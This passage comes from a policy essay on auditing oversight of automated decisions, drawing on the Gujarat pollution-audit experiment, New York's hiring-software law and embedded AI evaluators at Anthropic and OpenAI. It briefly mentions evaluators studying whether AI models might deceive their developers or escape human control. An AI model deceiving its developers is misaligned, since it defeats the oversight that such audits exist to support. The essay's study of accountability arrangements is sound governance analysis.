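The false readings tended to fall just below the limit. For suspended particles, a dust that damages health, 73% of the ordinary auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. Only 19% of the repeat readings were in that range, and 59% were over the limit. The auditors had apparently made up figures that would not attract attention.

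Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked in both systems at once. They reported higher pollution at factories that had not hired them than at factories that had. Much of the dishonesty therefore came from the terms on which auditors worked, and the improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining the reformed system.

The reform also led factories to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the ordinary group. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for them.

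### Which part of the reform worked?

We can't tell from the experiment which parts of the reform mattered most, because every factory in the reformed group got the whole package. Randomly assigning auditors might have achieved little by itself, or repeat visits might have been enough to produce most of the improvement. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that the accuracy bonus improved reporting further, but it doesn't come from comparing randomly assigned groups.

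They also give reasons to think the parts depend on one another. If auditors earn more but nobody repeats their readings, a factory can still bribe them. If somebody repeats the readings but the factory still picks the auditor, auditors can still win work by being known as lenient. And an auditor assigned at random has little reason to measure anything if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. A government that copied only the cheapest part would be trying something untested.

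More inspections by the government did not clearly work either. In a separate part of the project, retired staff of the regulator increased inspections at some factories from about two to four a year. According to preliminary results in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the regulator cited these factories for more violations, but their pollution did not fall significantly. The estimated fall was 0.1 standard deviations, so a modest effect remains possible. The researchers suggest that several steps still separated an inspection from the threat of a penalty.

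Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries or countries. But in one respect, repeat checks should work better for human oversight than for pollution. If nobody can edit the log of decisions, a second auditor can check exactly the same cases as the first, so any disagreement between them can't be due to a change in the cases. A factory's emissions, by contrast, can change between the audit and the repeat visit.

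Repeating a fifth of the work is also enough to catch auditors who cheat regularly. If each report has an independent 20% chance of a repeat check, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

### New York's law on hiring software

Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has allowed employers to use hiring software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity within the previous year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software. The audit covers the software's scores and not the managers who review them, but whether the law applies can depend on what the employer says about those managers.

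The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the city's rules, a tool meets this definition if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer is therefore exempt if its managers weigh the output against other evidence and don't let it dominate. The employer decides for itself whether its managers do this.

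In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers for the audit reports and notices to candidates required by New York City's law on automated hiring tools (Local Law 144). They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. An outsider can't tell whether the other employers broke the law, used no software it covers, or decided that their managers' discretion exempted them. The researchers call this "null compliance". Their study dates from the law's first year of enforcement.

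In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

The 17 violations in the Comptroller's audit are only potential ones, and one company may account for several. But two public bodies that looked at the same companies should not get such different results, and the most likely explanation is that the department's review was superficial. Without the audit, readers might have concluded from the department's figure of one in 32 that nearly every employer obeyed the law.

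The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. When the Comptroller's auditors phoned the city's 311 helpline with questions about hiring tools, three-quarters of their calls did not reach the right department.

New York's system therefore had weaknesses at every stage. Employers decided whether the law covered them, covered employers hired their own auditors, and the department rarely found a problem with either decision. The Comptroller rechecked the department's work, roughly as the engineering colleges rechecked the auditors' work in Gujarat, but did so only once, more than two years after enforcement began.

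### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI developers have recently started to let outside evaluators work in their offices. These evaluators mostly study whether AI models are dangerous and whether the developers' safety measures work, rather than whether managers oversee AI decisions about job applications. Their terms of access still show how much a company will allow a checker it has invited in.

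Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. The team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, as METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains.

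Anthropic can still remove confidential information. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that evidence had been redacted and which findings depended on it.

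Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR a few weeks earlier, under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had relied only on the company's internal report, while the later team saw far more confidential material. Better access can therefore make a conclusion more reliable while leaving readers with less of the evidence behind it.

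METR has used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably have left that out.

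Anthropic also pays an evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Such funding would resemble Gujarat's central pool, and it would be better still if whoever ran the pool also chose the evaluators.

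OpenAI's terms are stricter. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four outside organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce describes its agreement in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The non-profit will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests of how its models behave. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will say what access OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

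| | Gujarat after the reform | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the checker | Researchers, at random | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Access | Three visits a year | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, tests and records |
| Payment | Fixed fee from a central pool | None | None |
| Who sees the full findings | The regulator | METR and Anthropic | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
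| What the public sees | Not part of the reform | Conclusions, with confidential evidence removed | Findings on released models only, with possible redactions |
| Random repeat checks | 20% of readings | None announced | None announced |
| Reward for accuracy | Higher pay in the second year | None announced | None announced |

Like the reformed auditors in Gujarat, METR and Transluce don't depend on fees from the companies they assess, but they lack the other safeguards of random assignment and repeat checks. Even an unpaid evaluator needs the company's permission to return. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR acknowledges its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges's conclusion that METR is not a meaningful check goes too far, given the disagreement METR later published.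 But Gyges is right that METR lacks the secure authority of the reformed Gujarat auditors, whom factories could not send away.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. One idea under discussion was for the companies' employees to watch the evaluators at work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use, but less so for a finding that nobody reviewed last year's decisions, because publishing that finding puts nobody at risk.

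### Who may the checker talk to?

The rules on interviews matter most for human oversight, because the people who review AI decisions often know things that the log doesn't record. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the Apollo team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations in OpenAI's program seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations.

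Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Suppose an auditor of Poland's employment offices had worked under this rule, and advisers had said that their managers forbade them to override the algorithm. The auditor could have published this only if the offices confirmed it or other evidence, such as an email, supported it. Such a rule partly turns an independent finding back into a self-report. Auditors of human oversight should be free to report what several reviewers independently tell them.

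### Comparing the possible checkers

| Checker | Independence | Access | Skill | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | High, since the company can't dismiss it | Depends on its legal powers | Varies, and staff may know little about AI | Public money, so usually few checks |
| Auditor hired by the company | Low | Whatever the contract allows | Can be high | Low if the audit is superficial |
| Auditor assigned by a regulator | Fairly high, with repeat checks | Can be set by law | Same firms as above | A higher fee, plus the repeat checks |
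| Embedded evaluator | Medium, since the company can end the arrangement | The deepest of any outsider's | High for AI models | High, with few qualified people |
| Internal audit | Low | Complete | Knows the system and the staff | Lowest per case |

Regulators can be good checkers, as Norway's inspectors showed with the importers, but they need the power to demand evidence. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute. The ICO's inquiry into hiring software also depended on what employers chose to supply.

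Internal auditors can open every log and test reviewers every week, which no outsider has the resources to do. This makes them the best people to find problems early, but they shouldn't be the ones to certify to outsiders that there are none. Like hospital observers who watch their own unit, they may be lenient with colleagues. Even an honest internal audit may never be shared outside the company, which was one of the regulator's complaints about Coinbase. A legal duty to give the regulator internal test results would make these checks more useful, but it might discourage companies from testing.

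Embedded evaluators make most sense where the system is too complicated to understand from outside. Most employers, insurers and welfare offices are not in that position, because whether a manager opened an application before rejecting the candidate is much easier to check than whether an AI model might deceive its developer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI developers is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI. Auditors of human oversight have clearer things to measure, such as review times, unopened files and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. Their public reports also need few redactions, because the regulator can see the full evidence in confidence.

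For ordinary uses of AI, the best choice is probably an auditor assigned by the regulator and paid from a levy on companies, with a second auditor repeating a randomly chosen fifth of the work. This would apply the auditing arrangement tested in Gujarat to decision logs. Nobody has tested it on human oversight, so a regulator should begin with a randomised trial, as Gujarat did.

A rough calculation shows why the auditor's independence is worth paying for. In the earlier example, real review would cost a company $1.5 million a year, and the penalty had to be $150 million if the company had a 2% chance of facing a check that exposes half of all false claims. If every company faced such a check each year, a penalty of $3 million would be enough. But auditors in Gujarat's ordinary system reported about 65% of the readings over the limit as within it, compared with 14% in the reformed system.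 If auditors of human oversight hid false claims at the same rates, the penalty would have to be about $8.6 million with auditors the companies hired, and $3.5 million with assigned ones.

A large company should be able to afford the audit. Blind second review of 400 decisions costs about $4,000 at the rates above, and repeating a fifth of those reviews adds $800. Even if checking the logs, interviewing reviewers and planting errors made the whole audit ten times as expensive, it would cost $48,000, about 3% of what the company should be spending on review.

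A small employer that rejects 200 people a year could not justify a yearly audit. Gujarat exempted factories that discharged little wastewater, and a regulator could excuse small employers in the same way and check a few of them at random. Unlike New York, it should not let employers decide for themselves whether they qualify, because they could then avoid an audit by making the claim it is supposed to test.
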